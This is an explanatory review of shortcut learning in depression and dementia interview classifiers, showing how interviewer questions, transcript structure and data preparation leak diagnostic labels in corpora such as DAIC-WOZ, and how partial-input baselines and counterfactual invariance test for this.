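# Shortcut learning in text classifiers for clinical conversations, and how to test for reliance on structural cues

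## Shortcuts, clinical transcripts and the data used to study them

Text classifiers for clinical conversations predict from an interview transcript whether the patient has a condition such as depression or dementia. Researchers train them on transcripts labelled, for instance, as depressed or not depressed, and then test them on other transcripts. A classifier can score well without learning how illness shows in a person's language, which is what researchers hope it will learn. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained models on only the interviewer's side of a widely used set of depression interviews. On the development set, the labelled data that researchers use to choose between models, these models identified depressed participants better than the same kinds of model trained on the participants' answers.

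An interviewer-only model is not given the patient's words, so it can learn only from which questions were asked and when. Interviewers choose follow-up questions based on the patient's answers, so the questions contain some information about those answers. If a clinic asks different questions, or asks them in a different order, its questions may not contain that information, and the model would then have no basis for its predictions.

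### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of failure its name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but falls to chance when the shapes move. It had learned to use position, which predicted the label in the training pictures as well as shape did.

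Unlike an overfitted rule, which fails on new data of the same kind as the training data, a shortcut fails only when the data come from somewhere else. An ordinary test set therefore exposes overfitting but not shortcuts. If a research team splits one collection of interviews at random into training and test sets, every shortcut in the training set is also in the test set, and the test score includes any accuracy gained from it.

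Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case that is close to the situation with transcripts. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital from signs of how the scan was made, such as a metal token that one hospital's staff placed on it, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Similarly, a shortcut in a clinical transcript is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but stops doing so when interviews are conducted or recorded differently.

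An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in early twentieth-century Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to his trainer's unintentional body language, which gave away the answers. Interviewer-only models are an unusually close parallel because the person asking the questions also supplies the answer.

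A well-documented case in text classifiers comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models were answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The standard training set encouraged this, with 2,158 examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that went against it. To test for the shortcut, they built pairs for which the rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge". The four models they tested, including BERT, then among the best language models, had all scored well on the standard test. On the pairs that broke the rule, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%, and BERT got none of the pairs with swapped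 subject and object right.

Those models are now outdated, but researchers still use the method. They write down the shortcut they suspect, construct cases where it gives the wrong answer, and check whether the model follows it. McCoy and colleagues also found that adding such cases to the training data made the problem less severe, which suggests that the data caused much of it.

### What a transcript contains besides the patient's language

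Here is a short stretch of an invented interview, laid out as a data file would hold it.

| Line | Start (seconds) | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412.0 | Interviewer | how have you been sleeping |
| 2 | 414.9 | Participant | badly um maybe four hours a night |
| 3 | 421.3 | Interviewer | has a doctor ever told you that you have depression |
| 4 | 425.8 | Participant | yeah a few years back |
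| 5 | 428.2 | Interviewer | are you still getting treatment for it |
| 6 | 431.0 | Participant | no i stopped |

A structural cue is information in a transcript's form rather than in the patient's language. This fragment has three kinds. Turn structure is the pattern of who speaks when and for how long, which here is six short turns in strict alternation. Speaker labels are the entries in the third column, which let a model tell the two speakers apart or count their turns. Question templates are fixed questions that the interviewer reuses, so lines 1, 3 and 5 would appear word for word in other files. Even with the participant's lines hidden, line 5 reveals the answer in line 4, because an interviewer would not ask that question after a "no".

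DAIC-WOZ, the corpus behind the opening example, contains odder cues than these. Its documentation, USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, explains that software generated the interviewer's lines in the sessions numbered above 363. Each of those lines begins with a code for the recorded utterance, as in "yeah3 (yeah)". Three of these sessions have transcripts with no interviewer lines. Researchers change the form again when they clean the files. Patapati (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*, typed in the missing lines, replaced the codes with plain words, renamed the speakers "Therapist" and "Patient", and merged consecutive utterances by one speaker into a single turn. These steps are all reasonable, but they mean that the models in two papers on the same corpus may have received different structural cues.

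A structural cue need not be a shortcut. If depressed people tend to give brief answers no matter who is asking, turn length remains useful at a new clinic, and a model is right to use it. Some shortcuts also come from features other than structure. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, noticed that 17 of the 44 women in the DAIC-WOZ training set are classed as depressed, against 14 of the 63 men. A model with access to pitch can therefore gain from guessing the speaker's gender. When they balanced the training data by gender, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy explained below) of one audio model fell from 0.627 to 0.539. Balancing also made the training set smaller, but this probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because the score of a simpler model that used raw audio did not fall.

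### The corpora

Most of the evidence on structural cues comes from a few collections, and DAIC-WOZ is the central one. It belongs to a larger set of recordings. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch et al., 2014) introduced this set, which includes interviews conducted by people, by human-controlled characters and by autonomous characters. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California (USC ICT) collected the data from US veterans and members of the public around Los Angeles.

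DAIC-WOZ holds 189 interviews, most of them between 7 and 35 minutes long. The interviewer is "Ellie", an animated figure on a screen. A person in another room decided what Ellie would say, which is why the name includes "WOZ", for Wizard of Oz. The interviews are semi-structured, with a standard set of questions and follow-ups that depend on the answers. Ellie can produce only 191 different utterances, which Burdisso and colleagues list as including general questions, sympathetic remarks, expressions of surprise and "uh huh". In the training interviews, Ellie's lines use 232 distinct words and the participants' lines use 5,858. The designers wanted this uniformity so that every participant would face the same stimulus, but it also makes the question templates very easy for a model to recognise.

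The official split puts 107 interviews in the training set, 35 in the development set and 47 in the test set. The organisers of the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a competition that used the corpus, withheld the test labels. Many published results, including those of Burdisso and colleagues, are therefore based on the 35 people in the development set.

E-DAIC extends the collection to 275 interviews, split into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. According to the corpus manual, USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, a human controlled Ellie in sessions 300 to 492, and software ran sessions 600 to 718. Only the test set is entirely autonomous; the training and development sets mix the two kinds. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, who prepared the split for the competition, give the same account in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (2019). *When Consistency Becomes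 Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes the E-DAIC interviewer as fully automatic.

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, analysed the 189 older interviews and 86 new autonomous ones, 275 in total. If those 86 are all the autonomous sessions in E-DAIC, then 56 of them make up the test set and only 30 are left for training and development, alongside the 189 that a human controlled. A model trained on E-DAIC would then learn mainly from follow-up questions chosen by a person and be tested on ones chosen by a machine. This would make the E-DAIC test set a somewhat harder check for shortcuts than a random split, though the script and the participant population stay the same.

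E-DAIC includes transcripts of the participants only, so Watawana and colleagues used speech recognition to transcribe both speakers from the audio. The output had about 15 errors per 100 words when compared with the supplied participant transcripts. The researchers report no error rate for Ellie's speech, and one of their excerpts has Ellie saying "Thanks for watching!", which the software presumably inserted.

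The interview part of ANDROIDS, an Italian corpus, has 116 native speakers, 64 with depression and 52 controls of similar age, gender and education. The interviews were recorded on laptop microphones in mental-health centres, and the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The corpus has no official transcripts, so text studies depend on speech recognition here too. Its labels are better than those of the American corpora in that clinicians assigned them, using the criteria in DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis.

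In the best-known dementia corpora, the participant describes the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing from a standard language test, and the examiner says far less than Ellie does. The older, widely used collection is the Pitt corpus, part of the DementiaBank archive. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, pointed out that earlier studies of such speech often had several sessions from one person and classified each session separately. This can cause subject leakage, in which data from the same person appear in both the training and evaluation sets and the model can benefit from recognising the speaker. Their ADReSS dataset has 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 78 without, matched for age and gender. Its successor, ADReSSo, supplies audio without transcripts. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting cognitive decline using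 speech only*, set three tasks on it: detecting Alzheimer's dementia, estimating a score on a cognitive test, and predicting later decline.

The last source of data is the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948 and records their neuropsychological exams. In these exams, an examiner gives the participant tests of memory, language and attention. The recordings contain a good deal of the examiner's speech, and a fixed protocol shapes the order of the turns.

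### What "depressed" means in these labels

In DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, the label comes from the PHQ-8, an eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire covering low mood, loss of interest, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feelings of failure, concentration, and moving slowly or restlessly. Participants rate how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), as *Predicting Individual Depression Symptoms from Acoustic Features During Speech* (2024) describes. The total runs from 0 to 24. Participants who score 10 or more, the start of the "moderate" band, are labelled depressed. The "mild" band starts at 5.

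The PHQ-8 gives a self-report score, not a diagnosis. Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016), in *AVEC 2016*, call it a self-assessed, subjective questionnaire, and *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) likewise describes the task as predicting a screening label. Bailey and Plumbley, however, write that 57 of the 189 participants had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or depression. Lin reports that 30.2% of the same 189 scored 10 or more, which is also 57 people, so the "diagnoses" are very likely questionnaire totals. Lin also found that PHQ-8 totals in these interviews correlate at 0.84 with a measure of PTSD symptoms, so a model that predicts the label well may be detecting distress in general.

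Papers on DAIC-WOZ disagree slightly about how many participants in the training set were depressed. Burdisso and colleagues count 30 depressed participants and 77 others, while Bailey and Plumbley count 31 and 76. The cause is almost certainly session 409, which Patapati found has a PHQ-8 total of exactly 10 but a binary label of 0. The count therefore depends on whether a team uses the supplied label or derives it from the total. The problem is larger in E-DAIC. Ali, Fouda and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health*, list 20 sessions there, including 409, that are labelled "not depressed" despite totals of 10 or higher. Watawana and colleagues corrected mislabelled cases before training. Studies that did not correct them had a fair number of depressed people among their controls.

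### How the studies measure performance

Suppose a classifier reads the 35 development interviews of DAIC-WOZ, 12 from depressed participants and 23 from others, with these invented results:

| | Predicted depressed | Predicted not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed (12) | 9 | 3 |
| Not depressed (23) | 4 | 19 |

Its accuracy is 28 out of 35, or 0.80. Accuracy flatters a classifier when one class is common, though: a program that answered "not depressed" every time would be right in 23 cases, or 0.66, and would never find a patient. The F1 score looks at one class at a time. For the depressed class, precision is the share of "depressed" predictions that are correct (9 of 13, or 0.69), and recall is the share of depressed people whom the classifier finds (9 of 12, or 0.75). F1 combines them:

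$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives 0.72 for the depressed class, and the same calculation gives 0.84 for the other. Macro-F1 is 0.78, the unweighted average of the two, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. The program that always outputs "not depressed" has a macro-F1 of 0.40. Valstar and colleagues ranked the entries in the 2016 competition by macro-F1, and most later papers on the corpus report it.

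With so few people, a single prediction can change the score noticeably. If the classifier had caught one more of the 12 depressed participants, its macro-F1 would have risen from 0.78 to 0.82. A gap of 0.03 between two published models on this development set can therefore result from a different prediction on one interview.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen depressed participant higher than a randomly chosen participant who is not depressed. It is calculated from the classifier's scores before anyone sets a threshold, and 0.5 is guessing while 1 is a perfect ranking. Lin's language models, which had no training on these interviews, reached a median AUC of 0.59 from Ellie's lines alone. Models with similarly good AUCs can differ greatly in practice. Two of the models Lin compared had AUCs of 0.81 and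 0.80 in their typical set-ups. Among 100 people, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire, the first would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while the second would flag 80 and miss one.

### The two model types in the main studies

Burdisso and colleagues used the same two kinds of model as Watawana and colleagues. Both teams chose them because they work so differently. The Longformer is a transformer, the standard neural-network design for text, adapted to long documents. It compares most words only with their neighbours, while a few positions take in the whole text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a participant's side of a DAIC-WOZ interview averages about 1,600, so both teams took a pretrained Longformer, added a layer that outputs the label, and trained it further on the interviews.

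The graph convolutional network represents the corpus as a graph of words and interviews, without using word order. Links connect words that tend to occur together, and connect each interview to the words characteristic of it. The network mixes the values of each word and interview with those of its neighbours, in two rounds, to produce a probability of depression for every interview and every word. Researchers can therefore see which of Ellie's words the network associates with depression.

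## How the structure of an interview comes to predict the diagnosis

Interviewers unintentionally ask questions that correlate with the diagnosis, because their questions depend on the patient's answers, what they notice or already know, and the circumstances of the recording. Some of these links are less likely than others to hold at a new clinic.

### Routes from the diagnosis to the transcript

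The best-documented way that structure comes to predict the diagnosis is through scripted follow-up questions. Burdisso and colleagues print part of a DAIC-WOZ interview in which Ellie asks about a diagnosis of depression, then how long ago it was, then "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". The later questions, like line 5 of the invented transcript, presuppose that the participant answered yes. Participants with depression are more likely to have been diagnosed before, so they are more likely to answer yes and be asked about therapy. To classify this participant, the interviewer-only graph network relied on four questions from this part of the interview and ignored the one about the diagnosis.

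Psychiatric history is loosely linked to current depression. This participant was diagnosed at about age ten and last went to therapy as a teenager, whereas the PHQ-8 covers the last two weeks. The follow-ups record psychiatric history, which people who are not depressed now can also have. In an E-DAIC excerpt from Watawana and colleagues, Ellie asks a control participant the same therapy question, gets a firm no, and then asks why the participant stopped. Ellie asks a depressed participant who is still in therapy whether it is useful. A model can therefore learn from what follows the therapy question as well as from the question itself.

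In dementia recordings, the structure of an interview can predict the diagnosis even without a script. In *Influence of the Interviewer on the Automatic Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease*, Pérez-Toro, Bayerl and colleagues analysed the ADReSSo training set, which has 87 people with Alzheimer's disease and 79 without. The number and duration of interviewer segments both differed between the two groups. The researchers suggest that interviewers intuitively adapt to communicate better with patients. On this account, patients with dementia struggle with the task, so the interviewer helps, which changes the pattern of turns. This link probably holds up better than a scripted one, since most people would help a struggling patient. But how much they help varies from person to person, and the ADReSSo organisers did not say how many interviewers took part.

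They also did not say whether the interviewers knew the diagnoses. If they did, there would be a third route, in which the diagnosis affects a referral note or test score, which shapes the interviewer's expectations and therefore the choice of questions. Lin notes that DAIC-WOZ participants completed the PHQ-8 before the interview, so a score already existed when the operator began choosing Ellie's lines. ANDROIDS was recorded in mental-health centres, where an interviewer could easily know who was a patient. This route is worse than the others because it does not depend on anything the patient says. If an interviewer reacts to the patient's words, a model could in principle find the same information there, but if the interviewer reacts to a file, a model can get the right answer for a patient who has revealed nothing.

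The last route is through recording conditions rather than the interviewer's judgement. A person's diagnosis can determine where the team recruits and records them, and differences in staff, rooms, microphones or transcribers between sites change how the transcript looks. Pérez-Toro and colleagues got their best interviewer-only result from sound alone, and warned that their models might partly be classifying acoustic conditions. Speech recognition carries such differences into text. For ANDROIDS and E-DAIC, Watawana and colleagues treated the gaps between the participant's utterances as the interviewer's speech and ran speech recognition on them. Some of those gaps presumably contained silence, which speech recognition sometimes fills with stock phrases. A participant who pauses often could then have more "interviewer" lines, so the interviewer-only text would carry information about the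 participant's hesitations. The interviewer's speech can also be attributed to the participant. In the control excerpt, "why did you stop" appears as the participant's words, though it is plainly Ellie's question.

Researchers can also create such a cue while preparing the data. In *HiQuE*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave their model 85 slots, one for each topic Ellie can ask about, and filled a slot with zeros if the topic never came up. To balance the classes, they tripled the number of depressed training interviews by making copies with ten randomly chosen questions blanked in each. They did not do this for the control interviews, so having more empty slots predicted depression in the training data. This would, if anything, have lowered the model's score on the evaluation interviews, which had no blanked questions.

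A difference in form helps a model only if it correlates with the label. The older, hand-transcribed Ellie interviews look quite different from the newer autonomous ones, but depression is about as common in the older group (30.2%) as in the newer one (33.7%). The kind of interview would therefore be very little help in predicting who is depressed.

### What a new protocol does to the score

In an invented example, 30 of 100 interviewed people are depressed. The interviewer asks a follow-up about therapy in 24 of the 30 interviews with depressed people and in 14 of the 70 others. A classifier learns to predict depression whenever the interviewer asks this question. It classifies 24 depressed people and 56 controls correctly, so its accuracy is 0.80. F1 is 0.71 for the depressed class and 0.85 for the controls. The macro-F1 is therefore about 0.78, and many published models score no higher.

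The clinic then changes its protocol. The same 100 people come in, with the same symptoms, and the classifier applies the same rule.

| Protocol | Depressed people found | Controls wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up depends on the answer | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Everyone gets the follow-up | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Nobody gets the follow-up | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

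The last row is the more dangerous failure in practice, because an accuracy of 0.70 doesn't look like a breakdown.

A change in the prevalence of depression has a different effect. Suppose the original protocol stays in place but only 10 of the 100 people are depressed. With the same rates of asking, the rule flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 controls. Accuracy is still 0.80, but now fewer than a third of the flagged people are depressed. A classifier that read only the patient's language, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, would show the same drop in that share. Poor results at a new clinic are therefore not enough to show that a model used a shortcut. Researchers have to check whether the patients, the questions, or both have changed.

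### Why training favours these cues

Only about 30 of the 107 DAIC-WOZ training interviews are from depressed participants. Ellie's side of an interview averages 567 word pieces (standard deviation 79), while the participant's side is nearly three times as long and varies much more (standard deviation 894). Dividing each side's total length by its vocabulary size gives a rough average of 260 occurrences in the training data for each of Ellie's 232 words, and about 29 for each of the participants' 5,858 words. People can express hopelessness in hundreds of ways, many of which appear once or never in 30 interviews, whereas Ellie asks about therapy in the same words every time.

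Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. A 2026 paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, gives a condition for when the simple cue wins in a small linear model:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here α is the share of examples in which the cue agrees with the label, β_s is the strength of the cue in the input, and β_c is the strength of the genuine feature, which in this toy setting always agrees with the label. If both weights start at zero, their first updates are proportional to the two sides of the condition, so the weight with the larger side grows faster at first. In the invented clinic, the cue agrees with the label for 80 people out of 100, so 2α − 1 is 0.6. The cue's weight therefore grows faster at first if the cue is more than 1.67 times as strong as the genuine feature,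 even though the cue is less reliable. Loosely speaking, a question repeated word for word is a stronger signal than scattered signs in someone's language.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, bring in the amount of data. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The learner first pays to describe its model and then pays again wherever the model predicts badly. It therefore chooses the model p that minimises

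$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by the model's imperfect predictions. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. With more examples, accuracy becomes worth paying for. The switch comes at

$$N = \frac{L(\text{language}) - L(\text{cue})}{D(\text{cue}) - D(\text{language})}$$

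As a hypothetical example, if a model of depressed language takes 100 more bits to describe than the rule about the follow-up but saves 0.2 bits per interview, it becomes the better choice after 500 interviews. DAIC-WOZ has about 100 training interviews.

Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was a simpler but unreliable cue. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more. Across all set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. They also found that more data can do harm. When they added watermarks that were hard to learn but very predictive within the training data, networks with enough examples switched from shape to the watermarks. Similarly, a model trained on a large corpus of transcripts from many clinics could learn to recognise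 each clinic and use patterns specific to its interviewers.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The digit networks started from random weights, while a Longformer has already been trained on a great deal of text. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to learn, so a pretrained model might need fewer interviews before it relies mainly on the patient's language. Lin got weak results from Ellie's lines alone, using language models with no training on labelled interviews. This fits the idea that models learn this cue mainly from the labels. But Lin used fairly small models and had them rate symptoms, which is a different task from spotting patterns in a script.

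Researchers have not agreed on a measure of simplicity. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several in use, including the size of the smallest network that can learn a feature and the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes. Whether an interview includes one fixed question is a simple feature by both measures. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) reports an exception to the bias toward simple features. When the simple feature lay in a direction that the network's architecture picked up poorly, the network learned the complicated feature instead. One type of model may therefore rely on a cue that another does not, so testing more than one type is useful.

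### Counterfactual invariance

The question of whether a prediction would survive a new protocol has an exact form. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X for the input, f for the classifier and Z for whatever should not affect the prediction. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

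$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

apart from cases that have probability zero. If X is a transcript and Z is the interview protocol, each patient must get the same prediction under every protocol. The rule in the invented clinic fails as badly as possible. Between "everyone gets the follow-up" and "nobody gets it", all 100 predictions flip.

Nobody can interview the same patient twice with only the protocol changed, so Veitch and colleagues worked out what invariance implies for data that researchers can collect. The answer depends on what causes what. Illness affects how a patient talks, so in clinical interviews the label is a cause of the text. Under the causal graph they draw for such problems, an invariant classifier must satisfy

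$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

where Y is the label. In words, the predictions for depressed people must have the same distribution whatever the value of Z, and so must the predictions for controls. When the text is a cause of the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the condition can be different. If Z and the label are linked only by a common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

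The choice of condition matters in practice. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues planted a signal in Amazon reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", then trained BERT to predict the review score with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. With the penalty that matched the causal structure, swapping the planted signal changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best for the other penalty. Strong versions of the other penalty also badly reduced accuracy. In a test with natural reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the changes it was supposed to ignore.

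Clinical interviews do not fit this scheme neatly. Suppose Z is whether the follow-up appears. A model that reads only the earlier answer ("yeah a few years back") is invariant, because adding or removing a later question cannot change that answer. But the answer caused the follow-up, so the model's predictions will correlate with the follow-up among depressed people, and the model fails the check. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: their method discards too much information when the part of the text that Z does not affect is correlated with Z. Taking Z to be the whole protocol avoids this problem, but a corpus collected under one protocol then has only one value of Z, so there is nothing to compare.

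A classifier can pass the check and still rely on the follow-up question. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of such independence conditions limits how often predictions would change if the question were added or removed. For example, a classifier might label half of all participants depressed only if the follow-up is present, and the other half only if it is absent. If interviewers ask the question equally often in both halves, the classifier flags the same share of people with and without it. It therefore passes the check, even though adding or removing the question would flip every prediction.

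Fawkes and Evans also showed that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only the parts of the input that Z does not affect. If Z affects every part, the classifier has to give everyone the same output. Questions shape most of what a patient says, so strict invariance is probably too much to demand of a useful classifier. A more reasonable aim is to measure how often, and for whom, predictions change when Z changes. Measuring this requires edited transcripts or new interviews, because correlations in the existing transcripts are not enough.

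### Are interviewer questions a shortcut at all?

Burdisso and colleagues collected published F1 scores on DAIC-WOZ. Text models that used only the participant's lines scored between 0.60 and 0.84, while those that also used Ellie's lines scored between 0.77 and 0.86. Several of the teams that used Ellie's lines described them as context that helps a model find the important parts of the answers.

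There is a good argument for giving a model the interviewer's questions as well as the patient's answers. "Yes" and "no i stopped" mean nothing without the questions before them, and no clinician would want to assess a patient from half a conversation. Jung and colleagues point out that clinicians ask follow-ups to get more information when a first answer is not enough. They sorted Ellie's topics into 66 primary and 19 follow-up questions and built a model that uses this hierarchy. It reached an F1 of 0.79 on DAIC-WOZ, against 0.75 for the best of twelve earlier models, but the models differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure what the questions contribute. One could also argue that a follow-up only records what the patient has already said. A history of depression is a real risk factor, and on this view it hardly matters whether the model detects it from the patient's answer or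 from the follow-up.

A model can use the interviewer's questions without using them to interpret the patient's answers. Burdisso and colleagues note that therapists probe more deeply when they detect possible symptoms. A classifier that relies on this probing only repeats the interviewer's suspicion, which doesn't help the interviewer, and its score is little evidence of whether software can recognise depression in what people say. Watawana and colleagues argue that reliance on such probing may alone explain the gains credited to context.

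Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, cite this criticism but still place each of the therapist's questions before the patient's reply. They also tested their model without the questions. Including them raised macro-F1 from 86.90 to 87.31 on DAIC-WOZ and from 65.91 to 69.44 on E-DAIC. Error counts worked out from the per-class scores show that these gains involve few people. On DAIC-WOZ, the model made four errors either way, but with the questions it identified one more depressed participant and wrongly flagged one more control. On E-DAIC, errors fell from 12 to 10 because the model wrongly flagged two fewer controls, while it identified the same number of depressed participants. (The scores fit 33 and 55 interviews, slightly fewer than the 35 and 56 that the paper describes.) These differences are too small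 to show that context helps or that this model relies on a shortcut.

A model can use an interviewer's question to interpret the reply, or it can rely on the fact that the question was asked. The dispute tends to conflate these two uses, but a new protocol would distinguish them. If a clinic starts asking everyone about therapy, "yes" still means yes, so a model that uses the question to interpret the reply keeps its information. A model that relies on the question having been asked loses its cue entirely, as in the invented clinic. On interviews that follow the old protocol, the two models may get the same score from the same transcripts. Questions can therefore be legitimate context, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that a higher score on DAIC-WOZ is no evidence that a model uses them that way. Testing on E-DAIC, as both Jung's and Vyalla's teams did, doesn't settle the matter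 either, because those interviews follow largely the same script.

The strongest case for letting a classifier use follow-up questions is a screening service in which the same software will always ask the same questions by the same rules. Veitch and colleagues say that whether a dependency counts as spurious is a judgement for each use, and they prove that an invariant classifier can discard information that would have helped in every setting. In such a service, a classifier that uses the follow-ups could be reasonable. Its score would depend on the script as well as the model, so the service would have to test the classifier again whenever it revised the script. This argument does not apply to human interviewers, whose follow-ups vary and may reflect what they have read in the patient's file.

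Removing the interviewer's lines does not remove all trace of the questions. Jung and colleagues took their text features from the answers alone, but the empty slots still showed the model which questions Ellie had asked. Even a plain list of the participant's utterances reveals some of the questions. For example, someone who says "i haven't gone to therapy since i was a teenager" has almost certainly just been asked about therapy.

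## Experiments that train on one speaker's words only

The most direct way to measure how much an interviewer's questions reveal about the diagnosis is to train a classifier on nothing else. Researchers call such a classifier a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the procedure into four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
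2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened training examples.
4. Test it on the shortened test examples.

Researchers split each clinical interview transcript by speaker, train the same architecture once on the interviewer's lines and once on the participant's, and compare the scores. They retrain for this ablation because a model trained on both speakers might score poorly on the interviewer's lines alone only because its training data had no such transcripts. A model trained on just the interviewer's lines avoids this problem, so its score is a fair estimate of how well that architecture can classify interviews from those lines.

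### Where the test comes from

Researchers used partial-input baselines on other tasks before they tried them on interviews. Feng and colleagues recount that by 2017, researchers had found that a model could answer many questions about images without being given the images. Much of the debate about what such results mean has concerned natural language inference, the sentence-pair task in which McCoy and colleagues found shortcuts. SNLI, the first large English dataset for this task, has about 570,000 pairs. Crowdworkers saw an image caption and wrote a second sentence that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. Nobody should be able to label the second sentence without the caption, since whether "A boy is crying" is a contradiction depends on what the caption says.

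In 2018, two teams, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, trained models on the second sentence alone. Gururangan's model was right 67.0% of the time, according to Feng and colleagues, compared with about a third for guessing. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports that Poliak's model scored 35 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer. The crowdworkers had habits that revealed the label, such as using particular words when writing a contradiction.

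An interviewer who chooses a follow-up after hearing the patient's answer is in a similar position to a crowdworker who writes a sentence to fit a label, but a high score means something different in each case. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls predicting the label from one sentence alone ill-defined, so any score well above guessing points to a flaw in the data. An interviewer-only model, however, ought to do somewhat better than guessing, because the interviewer's questions respond to the patient.

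Clinical studies compare a model trained only on the interviewer's words with one trained only on the participant's, instead of comparing one model with chance. The result depends on how good the participant-only model is. The interviewer-only model can do better because the questions reveal a great deal about whether the participant is depressed, or because a hundred interviews are too few for the participant-only model to learn how depressed people talk.

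### The DAIC-WOZ development interviews

Burdisso and colleagues ran the test with a Longformer and a graph network on the 35 development interviews. They also combined the interviewer-only and participant-only versions of an architecture, labelling a participant depressed only if both versions did. Each model's published F1 scores fit only one set of counts, so we can work out how many people each model got right.

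| Architecture | Words used | Macro-F1 | Depressed people found (of 12) | Controls wrongly flagged (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant | 0.72 | 8 | 5 |
| Longformer | Interviewer | 0.84 | 10 | 3 |
| Longformer | Both models must agree | 0.79 | 7 | 1 |
| Graph network | Participant | 0.85 | 11 | 4 |
| Graph network | Interviewer | 0.88 | 11 | 3 |
| Graph network | Both models must agree | 0.90 | 10 | 1 |

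The interviewer-only version scored higher with both architectures. For the graph network, though, the difference between 0.85 and 0.88 is a single error, with three controls wrongly flagged instead of four. The 0.90, which was the best text-only result on this corpus at the time, reflects one fewer error than the 0.88. Requiring agreement made the Longformer worse than its interviewer-only version.

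The combined models also allow a person-by-person comparison of the two speakers. The interviewer-only and participant-only graph networks each found 11 of the 12 depressed participants, but each missed a different person. Across all participants, including controls, the networks disagreed on seven people. The interviewer-only network was right about four of them and the participant-only network about three, which is the most even split possible.

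For the Longformer, the corresponding numbers are seven and three. If the two versions were equally good, each of these ten disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. So these 35 interviews provide good evidence that Ellie's questions predict the label, but very little evidence that they predict it better than the participants' words do.

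The scores are also somewhat too high, because the team tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and reported the highest macro-F1. If 100 classifiers, each with a long-run accuracy of 75%, were tested independently on the 35 interviews, the best would get 32 or more right about three times in four, an apparent accuracy of at least 91%. Different settings of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the true inflation is smaller than in this example, but it isn't negligible.

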